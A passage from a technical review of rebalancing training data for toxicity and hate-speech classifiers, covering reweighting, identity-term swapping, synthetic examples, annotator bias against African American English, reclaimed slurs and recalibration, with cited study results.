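| FPR, identity | 3% | 11% | 3.5% | 12.9% |
| FPR, no identity | 1% | 6% | 1.1% | 6.4% |
| FNR, identity | 8% | 5% | 54% | 34% |
| FNR, no identity | 3% | 2% | 44% | 29% |

The original model therefore missed about half of all toxic comments, which the reported FNRs of 3 and 8 percent conceal.

The AUCs may be misleading too. If the researchers calculated them from the model's yes-or-no decisions instead of its scores, each AUC is the average of accuracy on toxic comments and accuracy on harmless ones. Based on the reconstructed rates, that average was between 0.71 and 0.77 before rebalancing and between 0.77 and 0.82 afterwards, which fits the published figures. If the AUCs were calculated this way, their rise doesn't show that the model ranks comments better, and lowering the threshold might have achieved much of it.

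The researchers concluded that rebalancing had reduced bias, because the ratios between the two groups' error rates fell. In the reconstruction, the ratio between the groups' false positive rates falls from about 3.3 to 2.0, but the difference between those rates grows from 2.5 to 6.5 percentage points. The published figures are rounded to whole percentages, which makes the first ratio very uncertain, but the difference grows however the figures were rounded. Per 1,000 comments that mention an identity, the new model catches 30 more toxic comments and wrongly flags 80 more harmless ones. A platform that removed flagged comments automatically would silence people in both groups more often, and the increase would be larger for people who mention an identity.

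The researchers also varied the size of one cell at a time. As they removed harmless comments that mention an identity, the gap between the two groups' false positive rates grew slightly. This fits the idea that training on these comments helps prevent similar ones from being wrongly flagged. Cell balancing has the drawback of removing many of them.

Their final test used 1,984 tweets by members of the US House of Representatives that mention an identity, which they assumed were all harmless. Perspective flagged 10.3 percent and the rebalanced model flagged 6.9 percent. A model can flag fewer harmless tweets simply by flagging less of everything, so these rates don't show which model is better overall. Perspective wrongly flagged a tweet about bias in the discipline of Black girls, while the rebalanced model wrongly flagged good wishes for Ramadan and a message for Transgender Day of Visibility.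 The researchers suggest that the training data had too few comments about religion and sexuality. Balancing comments that mention any identity against comments that mention none doesn't fix such shortages.

### When data collection creates the imbalance

Rebalancing can also cause the problem it is supposed to solve. Yee, Schoenauer Sebag and colleagues (2022), in *A Keyword Based Approach to Understanding the Overpenalization of Marginalized Groups*, audited a Twitter model for detecting "marginal abuse", meaning abusive content that didn't break the platform's rules. If an English tweet scored above a threshold, Twitter stopped recommending it to people who didn't follow its author. Twitter also used the scores to help rank replies and decide when to ask users to reconsider a post, but not to remove tweets. Wrongly flagging a tweet therefore reduced its author's reach.

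Twitter trained the model on two samples. The first was a random sample of 386,590 tweets, weighted by how often people had viewed each one, and only 2 percent were abusive. To find more abuse, Twitter also collected 128,068 tweets that its existing model had scored highly or that users seemed likely to report. About 30 percent of these were abusive, making up 83 percent of the abusive examples in the two samples combined.

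This amounts to class balancing during data collection. Giving every abusive tweet the same extra weight would raise all scores equally, but choosing tweets by an existing model's scores can bring in more tweets with words the model already links to abuse. Yee and colleagues concluded that the process had left harmless uses of many keywords underrepresented and warned of a feedback loop.

To find the affected words, they trained a simple model to predict which tweets the abuse model had wrongly flagged, then examined the 350 words with the heaviest weights. The list included identity terms such as "gay" and "muslim", but also country names, slurs that some groups have reclaimed, and "racist", which people often use when objecting to abuse. Starting from a list of identity terms would have missed many of these words.

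The researchers then added about 46,000 random tweets containing selected keywords, about 8,000 of which annotators labelled abusive. The difference in BPSN AUC between the best and worst keywords fell from 0.317 to 0.264, but the standard deviation across keywords barely changed, from 0.063 to 0.062. Precision-recall AUC, which summarises precision across different shares of abuse caught, fell from 0.657 to 0.645, which is less than the uncertainty of 0.017 in each figure. Yee and colleagues judged the new model better but described the fairness improvements as minimal.

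BPSN AUC rose for some keywords and fell for others, and the researchers couldn't explain why. They looked for correlations with the amount of data for each keyword, the share of it that was abusive and how much it had grown, but found nothing significant. They had only 33 keywords, so they could easily have missed a moderate correlation, and some test sets were tiny, such as the 165 tweets for "lesbian".

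The audit also had no control like the random passages in the Wikipedia experiment. The added tweets were several months newer than the original training data and closer in date to the test tweets, so some of the improvement may have come from having more recent data. Without error rates at Twitter's actual threshold, the audit can't show how many harmless tweets regained their reach.

### Weighting existing comments instead

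Zhang, Bai and colleagues achieved much the same effect without adding text. They grouped comments by identity terms and length, then gave each comment a Kamiran-Calders weight. If "gay" is the only feature considered, a toxic comment containing it gets a weight of 0.096 / 0.574 = 0.17, and a harmless one gets 0.904 / 0.426 = 2.12. In practice, a separate model estimates the toxic share for each combination of terms and length, which helps when a combination is rare.

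On the Wikipedia comments, weighting produced slightly smaller error gaps than adding passages. The average FPR gap per term was about 10 points with weighting, compared with 11 with the added passages, and the FNR gap was 5 points, compared with 6. But weighting had a slightly lower AUC on ordinary comments, 0.956 compared with 0.959. The researchers then repeated the comparison on 1.8 million CivilComments comments.

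| Method | AUC, ordinary comments | AUC, artificial sentences | Average FPR gap | Average FNR gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No balancing | 0.928 | 0.993 | 6.2 points | 6.6 points |
| 15,249 added comments | 0.928 | 0.999 | 0.4 points | 6.2 points |
| Weighting | 0.922 | 0.999 | 0.2 points | 5.1 points |

Both methods almost eliminated the FPR gap, but neither changed the FNR gap by a statistically significant amount. With weighting, the overall FPR on the artificial sentences fell from 3.5 to 0.1 percent, which left too few wrongful flags for a large gap between groups.

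Weighting takes less work than collecting new text, and these results give little reason to try collection first. But the tests used small neural networks and simple sentences. A larger model may memorise the few harmless comments that are given extra weight, and new examples would then have an advantage that this comparison couldn't detect. Both methods also assume that identity terms would be unrelated to toxicity in a fair dataset, even if people attack some groups more often than others.

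### Swapping identity terms

Engineers can also copy a comment, replace "he" with "she" or the reverse, and keep the label. If they do this for every comment that mentions a gender, each wording appears equally often with both genders, so gender no longer predicts the label.

Zhang, Bai and colleagues compared swapping with weighting on 12,097 tweets that experts had labelled sexist or normal. They measured gaps by adding up how far the error rates for women and men were from the overall rate. Swapping cut the false positive gap from 14.7 to 4.7 points and the false negative gap from 20.4 to 5.0, slightly better than weighting, which cut them to 5.7 and 8.6. But swapping also lowered AUC on artificial sentences from 0.673 to 0.651, which means the model ranked the harmless sentence above the sexist one in about a third of pairs. Weighting raised AUC to 0.686.

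Swapping identity terms can produce nonsense, such as "He gives birth", and the original label may not suit the new sentence. Swapping also gets harder with more groups. Wadhwa, Bhambhani and colleagues (2022) at LinkedIn partly addressed these problems in *Fairness for Text Classification Tasks with Identity Information Data Augmentation Methods*. They started with ten pairs of terms and found more using software that identifies words used in similar contexts. They then tested several methods on Wikipedia comments at a threshold of 0.5.

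| Method | Average change in score when the term changes | FPR | FNR | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No changes | 0.0084 | 7.4% | 17.3% | 91.7% |
| Adding altered copies | 0.0045 | 8.6% | 14.8% | 90.8% |
| Hiding identity terms | 0 | 7.8% | 17.4% | 91.2% |
| Penalising score changes in training | 0.0008 | 5.4% | 26.7% | 92.5% |

Wadhwa and colleagues favoured the last method, which made scores nearly independent of the identity term and kept overall accuracy high. But it also raised the false negative rate by more than nine points, which neither of those measures shows. A platform might undo part of that increase by lowering its threshold.

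Hiding identity terms completely discards information, even though it seems harmless in this table. Zhao, Zhang and Hopfgartner (2021) argue in *SS-BERT* that these terms are sometimes essential for recognising abuse. They found that BERT had wrongly flagged comments such as "men and women are segregated in mosques". They proposed a model that uses both the presence of an identity term and an estimate of how opinionated the comment is, and it wrongly flagged fewer comments than BERT. One weakness of this approach is that people often describe their own lives in opinionated language, and some abuse imitates factual reporting.

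### Examples written by language models

Language models can write many fluent examples, which makes it easier to balance many groups at once, and they can make subtler swaps than a word list. *Towards Fairness Assessment of Dutch Hate Speech Detection* (Bauer, Kaushal and colleagues, 2025) started with 2,649 Dutch posts containing identity terms and used a language model to rewrite them so that they mentioned other groups. The new terms came either from the model or from a fixed list. The paper compared this approach with two simpler methods, one based on dictionaries and one that kept only swaps that a smaller language model rated at least as likely as the original sentence.

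The language model usually wrote better Dutch, but it made some strange substitutions. When it used the fixed list, it turned an idiom for discrediting someone, literally "to make someone black", into "to make someone white". When it chose its own terms, it replaced a football club's colours with words about education.

The researchers trained a Dutch version of BERT on each set and tested it on short sentences that differed only in the identity term. The first two columns show the average change in the model's output when the term changes, on a scale from 0 to 1. The last column shows the equalized odds difference, which measures how far error rates differ between groups.

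| Training data | Harmless sentences | Toxic sentences | Equalized odds difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.36 | 0.11 | 0.53 |
| Language model, free choice | 0.011 | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| Language model, fixed list | 0.001 | 0.32 | 0.25 |
| Likelihood-based swaps | 0.001 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| Dictionary swaps | 0.003 | 0.28 | 0.36 |

Every method made verdicts on harmless sentences almost independent of the group mentioned, but verdicts on toxic sentences became less consistent. Bauer and colleagues suspect that unrealistic examples introduced noise. Another possible explanation is that the models became less likely to flag anything. On ordinary test posts, the share of offensive posts they recognised fell from 91 percent to about 80 percent. Harmless sentences would then score well below the threshold for flagging whichever group they mentioned, while more of the toxic ones would score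 close enough to it for the group mentioned to decide the verdict.

The likelihood-based swaps produced the smallest gap between groups despite their poor grammar. But they supplied 49,104 posts, more than three times as many as the language model wrote when choosing freely, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the posts' quality from the effect of their number.

In the much larger *PersonaHate*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked eight language models to write short monologues in which 2,285 invented characters expressed positive or negative views about 34 groups. Six automated judges classified each of the 791,283 usable texts, and a text counted as hateful if at least four labelled it hateful. The researchers then selected up to 1,000 hateful and 1,000 harmless texts for each group, for a total of 67,452. In a sample of 400, the automated label matched the majority view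 of three human annotators 87 percent of the time.

After training on this set, the language model Llama-3.1-8B improved its average F1 score on four hate speech benchmarks from 70.7 to 78.4 percent. F1 combines precision with the share of violations caught, so a higher average doesn't show whether the model wrongly flags fewer harmless posts about each group. *ToxSyn-PT* (2025) describes a Portuguese dataset that a language model expands from 40 toxic and 40 harmless human-written sentences for each target group. The dataset also includes neutral text unrelated to any minority, to reduce overfitting to particular groups. Equal numbers of examples alone don't guarantee equal error rates across groups.

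Moderation by large language models can still depend on which identity group a post mentions. When Wang and Song changed only the identity term in hateful sentences, the verdict changed for 0.9 to 10.5 percent of the sentence templates, depending on the model. In some of these cases the model missed abuse, and adding harmless examples could make it miss more. A team that adds such examples should therefore also add hateful ones that target the groups for which its model tends to miss abuse.

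The subject matter of the harmless examples also matters. The *PersonaHate* monologues express opinions about a group, whereas many wrongly flagged posts are festival notices, holiday greetings or remarks by people about themselves. A team could ask a language model to write variations on harmless posts that its own system has wrongly flagged. The team would need to keep other real posts for testing, including veiled attacks that use the same identity terms, because a model trained to allow the greetings may now miss the attacks.

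## When labels or hidden structure defeat balancing

Every balancing method described so far relies on correct labels and on some evidence of a violation that doesn't depend on the group. If annotators label greetings in one dialect as abusive, adding more labelled posts in that dialect can make the classifier worse. If the same slur appears in attacks and in friendly posts between members of the group it has been used to insult, reweighting the training data alone can't enable a model to distinguish the two uses.

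### What mislabelled posts do to error rates

Suppose a platform has 1,000 posts in African American English (AAE), a dialect common among Black Americans but not limited to them, and 1,000 in other English. In each group, 100 posts break the rules and 900 are harmless. Annotators label every post correctly except 90 of the harmless AAE posts (10 percent), which they mark as violating. The labeled data has 190 violations in AAE and 100 in the other group, although the true violation rates are equal.

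Engineers then rebalance the data until the system satisfies equalized odds against these labels, with a false positive rate (FPR) of 5 percent and a false negative rate (FNR) of 20 percent in both groups. The system flags about 40 of the 810 AAE posts labelled harmless. It flags 80 percent of the AAE posts labelled violating, and if that share holds for the 90 harmless posts mislabelled as violating, it flags 72 of them. In total, it wrongly flags about 112 of the 900 harmless AAE posts, a true FPR of 12.5 percent. The other group's true FPR is 5 percent, but an audit based on the same annotators' labels would find no gap.

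More generally,

true FPR = (1 − m) × measured FPR + m × h

where m is the share of harmless posts that annotators mislabel and h is the share of those mislabelled posts that the system flags. If the mistakes are random slips, the model can't learn to repeat them, so h stays near 5 percent and so does the true FPR. If the mistakes follow a dialect, the model can learn them. At worst h is 100 percent, and the true FPR is 14.5 percent.

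Balancing also changes how much the annotators' mistakes influence training. Suppose the model recognises AAE and can tell truly harmless posts from violating ones, but can't tell which harmless AAE posts the annotators mislabelled. Its score for any harmless AAE post is then the weighted share of such posts that were mislabelled.

| Method | Weight on mislabelled AAE posts | Weight on correctly labelled harmless AAE posts | Score of a harmless AAE post |
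|---|---|---|---|
| No balancing | 1 | 1 | 0.10 |
| Class balancing | 3.45 | 0.58 | 0.40 |
| Kamiran-Calders | 0.76 | 1.06 | 0.07 |
| Cell balancing | 2.63 | 0.62 | 0.32 |

A harmless post in the other group scores 0 in every row. Class balancing and cell balancing amplify the labelling mistakes because they give extra weight to everything labelled violating. With a threshold of 0.3, either method would make the system flag every harmless AAE post. Kamiran-Calders reweighting does slightly better than no balancing because it removes a false difference in base rates, but it also gives less weight to the 100 genuine violations in AAE.

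### How annotators label African American English

In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) traced this kind of error from annotators to models. Perspective gave a toxicity score of 0.06 to "I saw him yesterday" and 0.95 to its African American English equivalent, "I saw his ass yesterday".

The researchers took two widely used Twitter datasets and used software to estimate each tweet's dialect from its words. In both, tweets that seemed to be in AAE were more likely to be labeled "offensive" or "abusive". They then trained a classifier on each dataset and compared its errors on AAE and "white-aligned" English, the software's category for language typical of white Americans.

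| Dataset and label | Wrongly applied to AAE tweets | Wrongly applied to white-aligned tweets |
|---|---|---|
| First dataset, "offensive" | 46.3% | 9.0% |
| Second dataset, "abusive" | 26.0% | 4.5% |

On the first dataset, overall accuracy was 94.3 percent for AAE and 87.5 percent for white-aligned English, so a team that compared only accuracy would have missed the problem and concluded that the classifier favoured AAE. The true gap in wrongful flags may be wider than the table shows, because these rates leave out any harmless AAE tweets that annotators labelled offensive.

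Sap and colleagues collected new labels for 1,351 tweets to test whether annotators would judge differently with more context. One group of workers saw only the text, a second also saw the estimated dialect, and a third was prompted to consider the author's likely race. The share of African American English tweets that workers said could offend someone was 42.5 percent with text alone, 33.1 percent with the dialect and 30.1 percent with the race prompt. Some workers may have changed their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced, so the lower figures aren't necessarily correct. Still, labels that change this much with the instructions are a poor basis for measuring a false positive rate.

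A platform can run the same test on a sample of its own data. If context changes many labels in one group and few in another, the team should correct the labels before balancing the data. In the example above, all 90 mistakes are among the 190 AAE posts labelled violating, so reviewing those 190 would find every mistake without relabelling all 2,000.

### Correcting the model or correcting the labels

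Relabelling costs money, so researchers have looked for ways to train a fair model on the labels they already have. Mozafari, Farahbakhsh and Crespi (2020), in *Hate Speech Detection and Racial Bias Mitigation in Social Media*, reweighted tweets by the phrases in them, without using group labels. For each two-word phrase, they calculated what weighted share of the tweets containing it belonged to each class. They then searched for weights that made every phrase predict any one class as weakly as possible, with a penalty for large weights.

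They trained BERT on two datasets, with and without these weights, and applied the models to 10,000 AAE tweets and 10,000 white-aligned tweets. The table shows the average probability each model assigned to each label for AAE tweets, divided by the average for white-aligned tweets.

| Label | Ratio before reweighting | Ratio after reweighting |
|---|---|---|
| Racism | 10.6 | 3.7 |
| Sexism | 2.9 | 2.6 |
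| Hate | 2.2 | 1.4 |
| Offensive | 2.5 | 1.8 |

The average probability of "offensive" fell from 36 to 19 percent for AAE tweets and from 14 to 11 percent for white-aligned ones, so both the difference and the ratio shrank. But the test tweets were unlabeled, so the experiment can't show how many of the remaining flags were wrong. Mozafari and colleagues conclude that substantial racial bias remains. The F1 score fell from 81 to 78 on one dataset and from 91 to 86 on the other. Part of that drop may be harmless, because a model that stops copying annotators' mistakes will agree with their labels less often.

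*Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* (Zhou, 2020) compared correcting the model with correcting the labels. One method trained the main model alongside a second model whose only input was the estimated dialect, so that the main model would rely on other evidence. Other methods kept a third of the training data, chosen to exclude examples that a model could classify correctly from superficial patterns.

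For the relabelling method, Zhou used the language model GPT-3 to rewrite AAE tweets labelled toxic in white-aligned English. If a classifier judged the rewrite harmless, Zhou changed the original tweet's label to harmless. This changed 954 of 8,260 labels. Zhou also tested each model on 12,000 tweets whose authors had reported their race in a survey.

| Training data or method | FPR on AAE tweets | White authors' tweets flagged | Black authors' tweets flagged | Difference |
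|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original data | 16.8% | 7.2% | 12.6% | 5.4 points |
| Second model for dialect | 16.1% | 7.5% | 12.6% | 5.1 points |
| Random third of the data | 16.7% | 8.3% | 13.2% | 5.0 points |
| Hardest third of the data | 13.7% | 6.4% | 11.7% | 5.3 points |
| Relabelled data | 12.7% | 6.9% | 10.6% | 3.7 points |

Relabelling did best on both tests, even though it changed only about one in nine of the toxic AAE labels. Its advantage is probably larger than the FPR column shows, because the test set kept its original labels. The column therefore leaves out harmless tweets that annotators had marked toxic, which relabelling should help most.

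Zhou and two colleagues checked 50 of the relabelled tweets and on average agreed with 84 percent of the new labels. At that rate, perhaps 150 of the 954 changes were wrong, and some of those tweets may have been real abuse. Zhou warns against using the method in practice, partly because GPT-3 had probably seen little AAE, and recommends recruiting annotators who speak or study the dialect.

### Who the annotators are

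Recruiting Black annotators may do little to improve labels for AAE, because race alone is a weak guide to how people label it. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) asked 641 Americans to rate 15 posts and answer questions about their beliefs. White and Black participants didn't differ significantly in how offensive they found the AAE posts. With only five such posts and about 80 Black participants, the study could have missed a small difference.

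Participants' beliefs had more influence. In a second study, 173 people rated 571 posts, and conservative participants rated AAE posts as more offensive and more racist than liberal participants did. These associations were fairly small. In the first study, participants who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs tended to find posts that attack Black people less offensive, and this association was much stronger (a correlation of −0.51).

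Annotators with such beliefs would therefore label some harmless posts by Black people as violating and some attacks on Black people as harmless. Balancing would treat both labels as correct, so Black users could have more harmless posts removed and see more abuse. Sap and colleagues recommend recording annotators' attitudes as well as their demographics, and training models to predict how opinions divide instead of a single majority label.

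### Why class and group are linked

Even with perfect labels, whether balancing works depends on why class and group are linked in the data. Schrouff and colleagues analysed this with causal graphs, diagrams whose arrows run from causes to effects. If hostility makes an author choose certain words, the arrow runs from hostility to words. If a third factor affects both class and group, it creates a link between them, called a spurious path, even though neither causes the other.

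Suppose a team collects abusive posts by searching for insults near the word "Muslim", and collects harmless posts at random. The search creates a spurious path between abuse and mentions of Muslims. Breaking that link by balancing should work well if the author's hostility causes the wording, and if hostile authors use similar wording whoever they mention. (This moderation example and those below are illustrations, since the experiments used images and product reviews.)

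The researchers built a small task for each of four situations. Three used the handwritten digits described earlier, where the model decides whether a digit is below five and a strip of coloured noise represents the group. The fourth used Amazon reviews. They tested each trained model on a mix like its training data and on a neutral mix in which the misleading signal was unrelated to the class.

| Task and training data | Accuracy, training mix | Accuracy, neutral mix | Worst-group accuracy | Equalized odds gap |
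|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, colour linked to class | 93.7% | 71.7% | 38.0% | 0.539 |
| Digits, balanced | 87.1% | 88.0% | 83.6% | 0.018 |
| Reviews, class balancing only | 65.8% | 55.8% | 9.2% | 0.542 |
| Reviews, class and group balanced | 57.4% | 58.3% | 39.9% | 0.060 |
| Digits with a second factor, balanced | 76.9% | 64.7% | 55.5% | 0.094 |
| Digits with an entangled signal, balanced | 90.3% | 67.2% | 0.0% | 0.554 |

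The first two rows show the favourable case. The digit's class determines its shape, colour is only spuriously linked to the class, and balancing almost eliminates the gap.

### When the text causes the label

In the review task, the model predicted whether readers would find a review helpful. Here the features cause the label, because people read the text and then vote. The researchers added a meaningless ending to common words, such as "thexxxx" or "theyyyy", and linked the choice of ending to the votes. Balancing cut the gap from 0.542 to 0.060, but accuracy on the training mix fell from 65.8 to 57.4 percent.

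That fall exaggerates how much balancing reduces accuracy, because the first model got some of its accuracy from the planted endings. On the neutral mix, the balanced model was slightly more accurate. A comparison with another remedy, a training penalty that grows if the model's scores depend on the group, gives better evidence that balancing reduces accuracy. With similar penalties, models trained on the original data were more accurate than models trained on balanced data, across test sets with different links between ending and votes.

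Balancing can do this damage by creating a link between a group and a feature of its posts. Suppose half the posts in each of two online communities contain an insult. Readers in community A report posts more often, and partly for that reason moderators label 80 percent of its insulting posts as violating, compared with 40 percent in community B. They label no other posts as violating. The communities are the same size, so Kamiran-Calders reweighting brings both to a violation rate of 30 percent, but in the weighted data insults appear in 42 percent of A's posts and 56 percent of B's.

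If engineers balance the data and then add a penalty for scores that depend on the community, the model will have to ignore some of the information in an insult. For this case, Schrouff and colleagues recommend using the penalty without balancing first. In moderation, worse results from balancing plus the penalty than from the penalty alone would be a warning sign.

### When a second factor remains

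Balancing class against one group leaves misleading links between class and other features in place. In the second digit task, the researchers added a green cross on the left or right of each image and linked its position to the class. They balanced the classes against colour but not against the cross's position. The equalized odds gap was only 0.094, so an auditor who checked only that gap might have approved the model. But accuracy fell from 76.9 to 64.7 percent on the neutral mix, where the cross no longer helped.

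The way people collect a moderation dataset can introduce a second factor that predicts the label. Mozafari and colleagues describe a dataset of sexist tweets whose creators searched for the hashtag of an Australian cooking show, because its female contestants attracted a lot of abuse. If a team balanced those tweets so that mentions of women no longer predicted sexism, a classifier could still learn to associate the show with sexism and flag harmless tweets from its fans.

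A sign of this problem is a model that does well on test data from the same source but badly on posts collected another way. Once the team finds the second factor, it can balance for that too, or collect harmless examples on the same topic. A fairness penalty is a poor substitute. In the digit task, it made the model rely even more on the cross, and worst-group accuracy fell to chance.

### When one signal carries both class and group

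In the last digit task, the noise was one colour when the digit was low and the image belonged to the first group, and a second colour in every other case. The colour therefore depended on class and group together, which Schrouff and colleagues call an entangled signal. After balancing, the gap was still 0.554, and the model got every image wrong in one combination of class and group.

Reclaimed slurs have a similar structure. These are words once used mainly to insult a group that some of its members now use among themselves with pride or affection. Imagine a perfectly balanced dataset of 400 posts, in which members and outsiders each wrote 100 violating posts and 100 harmless ones. The slur appears in every violating post, and also in every harmless post by members. Of the 300 posts that contain it, 200 are violating, so a model that relies on the word gives all 300 a score of 0.67. With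 a threshold of 0.5, the system flags all the harmless posts by members and none of those by outsiders.

Real posts contain other clues, but language models have often failed to use them. For *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias*, Dorn, Morstatter and colleagues (2024) made 109 templates from tweets by non-binary users and inserted different LGBTQ+ slurs. Six transgender and non-binary annotators judged whether each post would be harmful if written by a member of the group, and if written by an outsider. The five models tested did worst on posts whose wording suggested the author was a member, with F1 scores of 0.24 or less.

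F1 tends to be low when few posts are truly harmful, as here, which partly explains that figure. But the researchers also found that the models wrongly flagged many of the harmless ones. Telling the models who the author was and asking them to reason step by step brought only limited improvement. The models are now old, but reclaimed slurs still accounted for much of the difference in wrongful flags that Wang and Song found in 2026.

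Even people who know the author's identity may disagree about whether to report a post containing a slur. In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) asked 21 annotators from Black, LGBTQIA+ and women's communities to judge 100 posts for each of three slurs. Agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), was 0.15 for the f-word, 0.06 for the n-word and 0.21 for the b-word. When annotators were told to assume that the author belonged to the group the slur targets, agreement on whether to report a post was still only 0.18.

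The annotators came from networks for people who work in AI, so they don't represent their communities. But even this fairly similar group disagreed a lot, so a dataset's "correct" label for such a post depends heavily on which members labeled it. For two of the three slurs, Perspective's scores were closer to the judgments people made when they assumed an outsider had written the post. Scoring posts that way makes members' posts more likely to be wrongly flagged.

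A team can find this problem by testing its system separately on reclaimed slurs. *HateCheck* (2020) includes a category for them, and members of the relevant groups confirmed that every example was a realistic reclaimed use. Passing shows that a system can handle clear cases. When members disagree about a post, the platform could leave the decision to the community's own moderators or require stronger evidence than the word itself before acting. In the digit task, a moderate fairness penalty greatly improved worst-group accuracy because the model could use the digit's shape instead. The same penalty can work for slurs only if the post or its context contains other evidence of hostility.

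### Groups that overlap

Balancing a dataset for race and then for gender doesn't necessarily balance it for Black women. Suppose a dataset has equal numbers of comments about Black women, Black men, white women and white men. In the groups about Black women and white men, 20 percent of comments break the rules, compared with 10 percent in each of the other two groups. The rate is then 15 percent for each race and each gender, even though it is 20 percent for Black women.

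| | Women | Men | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 20% | 10% | 15% |
| White | 10% | 20% | 15% |
| Both | 15% | 15% | 15% |

Neither race nor gender alone predicts violations here, so Kamiran-Calders reweighting for either one gives every comment a weight of 1 and changes nothing. But a model that detects the combination of race and gender will give a comment about a Black woman 2.25 times the odds of being a violation that it gives an equally suspicious comment about a Black man. With the bell curves from the earlier worked example and a threshold of 0.5, the FPR would be 4.5 percent for comments about Black women and 1.8 percent for comments about Black men. An audit by race alone or gender alone would miss this difference completely.

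Balancing every combination soon becomes impractical. The eight identities in CivilComments can combine in 255 ways. If the 17,784 toxic training comments that mention an identity were spread evenly over these combinations, each would have about 70, but in practice many would have almost none. The weights for those combinations would depend on a handful of comments. A team can choose a few combinations based on user complaints or its own error analysis, and collect enough examples of each to train and test on. For the rest, it can estimate the toxic share with a separate model, as Zhang, Bai and colleagues did when they weighted combinations of identity terms and comment length.

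### When nobody knows the group

A platform can search for identity words, but it rarely knows an author's race or sexuality. Engineers may try to infer these from language. In one survey-based dataset, Sap and colleagues found that the estimated probability of African American English (AAE) correlated at only 0.21 with whether authors said they were African American. Many Black authors write in AAE only sometimes or never, and some authors who aren't Black use it.

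Balancing is much less effective when software has to guess which group each post belongs to, even if the guesses are fairly accurate. Suppose two groups of equal size have base rates of 20 and 10 percent, and software assigns 80 percent of each group's posts to the right group, with mistakes unrelated to the class. Kamiran-Calders reweighting gives both inferred groups a base rate of 15 percent. The true groups end up at 18.3 and 11.7 percent, so balancing has removed only about a third of the difference between them, although a check of the inferred groups would find no difference left.

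This happened in Zhou's results. Training on the hardest third of the data cut the FPR on tweets estimated to be in AAE by three points, but the difference between self-identified Black and white authors barely changed.

Giving a model a guess about the author's group membership hasn't helped much either. Tedeschini and Fasulo (2026), in *AIWizards at MULTIPRIDE*, trained one model to predict whether an author belonged to the LGBTQ+ community and combined what it had learned with a second model that looked for reclaimed slurs. On Italian and Spanish posts, the combined system was statistically no better than an ordinary BERT-based classifier. Using it would also mean storing guesses about users' sexuality, which could harm people if they leaked.

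Methods that don't need group labels, such as the phrase weights Mozafari and colleagues used, avoid that risk in training. The platform still needs real group labels to check whether these methods worked, and it can get labels for a test set from a voluntary survey. In the survey behind Zhou's comparison, 4,132 participants gave their race and Twitter handle, but only 374 were African American, so a platform may need to invite more people from smaller groups.

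### Whether imperfect balancing is better than none

Few real datasets meet the conditions for balancing to work perfectly, but it can still be worth doing. Schrouff and colleagues tested this on CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs in which few of the men are blond. They evaluated every model on a balanced set of 400 images.

| Training method | Accuracy | Worst-group accuracy | Equalized odds gap |
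|---|---|---|---|
| Original data | 79.1% | 31.4% | 0.243 |
| Balanced data | 83.9% | 67.4% | 0.125 |
| Balanced data and a pretrained model | 87.4% | 72.6% | 0.111 |
| Original data with a fairness penalty | 81.3% | 14.6% | 0.001 |

Balancing halved the equalized-odds gap and more than doubled worst-group accuracy. The penalty eliminated the gap, but the model misclassified 85 percent of the images in its worst group. A team that chose by equalized odds alone would therefore have picked the worst model for the people in that group.

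Pretraining on other images barely reduced the remaining gap, which suggested to the researchers that poor image features weren't the main cause. Worst-group accuracy under the penalty was low, as it was in the digit task with the green cross, so they suspected a second factor. A moderation team without a causal graph could run the same comparisons on its own data.

Results on photographs are only indirect evidence about moderation, but Idrissi and colleagues found that cell balancing also raised worst-group accuracy on CivilComments. Nobody had shown that CivilComments meets the conditions for perfect balancing.

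These gains are a good reason to try balancing when the labels are reliable, even if the links between class and group are unclear. The case for balancing is much weaker when annotators' mistakes vary by group. In the AAE example, cell balancing tripled the score of a harmless post, and an audit against the same labels couldn't have detected the harm. A team with a limited budget should therefore first pay for a few hundred careful labels in each group, giving annotators enough context to understand each post, and use them to check its existing labels.

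## Setting thresholds and using confidence after rebalancing

A few hundred carefully labelled posts in each group are also useful after training. Rebalancing changes what a model's scores mean, so a platform needs labelled posts to choose new thresholds and identify which decisions are uncertain enough for human review.

### Turning scores back into probabilities

A model trained on balanced classes behaves as if half of all posts break the rules, so its scores overstate the risk wherever violations are rarer. Let s be the score, b the base rate in the balanced training data and p the base rate among the posts the system will judge. The probability of a violation is then

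s × (p / b) / [s × (p / b) + (1 − s) × (1 − p) / (1 − b)]

Suppose 1 percent of a platform's posts break the rules, and a class-balanced model gives a post a score of 0.9. The top of the fraction is 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.018, and the bottom is 0.018 + 0.1 × 1.98 = 0.216, so the probability that the post breaks the rules is about 8 percent. An engineer who read the score as a probability would expect nine in ten such posts to be violations, but only about one in twelve would be.

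The value of p has to come from a random sample of live posts, not from the original training data. On this platform, a score of 0.9 from a model trained on unbalanced CivilComments data would mean about a 42 percent chance that the post violates the rules. The formula also assumes that violating posts on the platform resemble those in the training data and that only the proportions differ.

Correcting a cell-balanced model is more awkward, because each group has its own base rate. With the CivilComments rates of 16.4 and 7.9 percent, a score of 0.9 becomes 0.64 for a comment that mentions an identity and 0.44 for one that doesn't. Both are accurate probabilities, but a platform that applied one threshold to them would restore the identity penalty that balancing removed. In the earlier bell-curve example, its decisions would be the same as if it had never balanced the data. A platform could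 avoid this by making decisions with the balanced score and showing reviewers the corrected probability.

### Recalibrating with real data

The formula works only if balancing changed the scores in the expected way, but recalibration doesn't need that assumption. Engineers fit a curve from scores to observed violation rates, using labelled examples in their natural proportions that the model hasn't trained on. Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve, and isotonic regression fits a series of steps that never go down.

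Liu (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, compared the two approaches on five public datasets of tabular records, with between 1.9 and 70 common examples for each rare one. Liu used random forests and gradient boosting, which both combine many decision trees. To calculate expected calibration error, Liu sorted predictions into ten score ranges, compared the average score in each range with the true share of positives, and averaged the differences.

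| Training data | Calibration error, five datasets | Calibration error at 70 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Unbalanced | 0.052 | 0.008 |
| Class weights | 0.058 | 0.009 |
| Rare examples repeated | 0.064 | 0.010 |
| SMOTE | 0.061 | 0.019 |
| Common examples removed | 0.186 | 0.395 |
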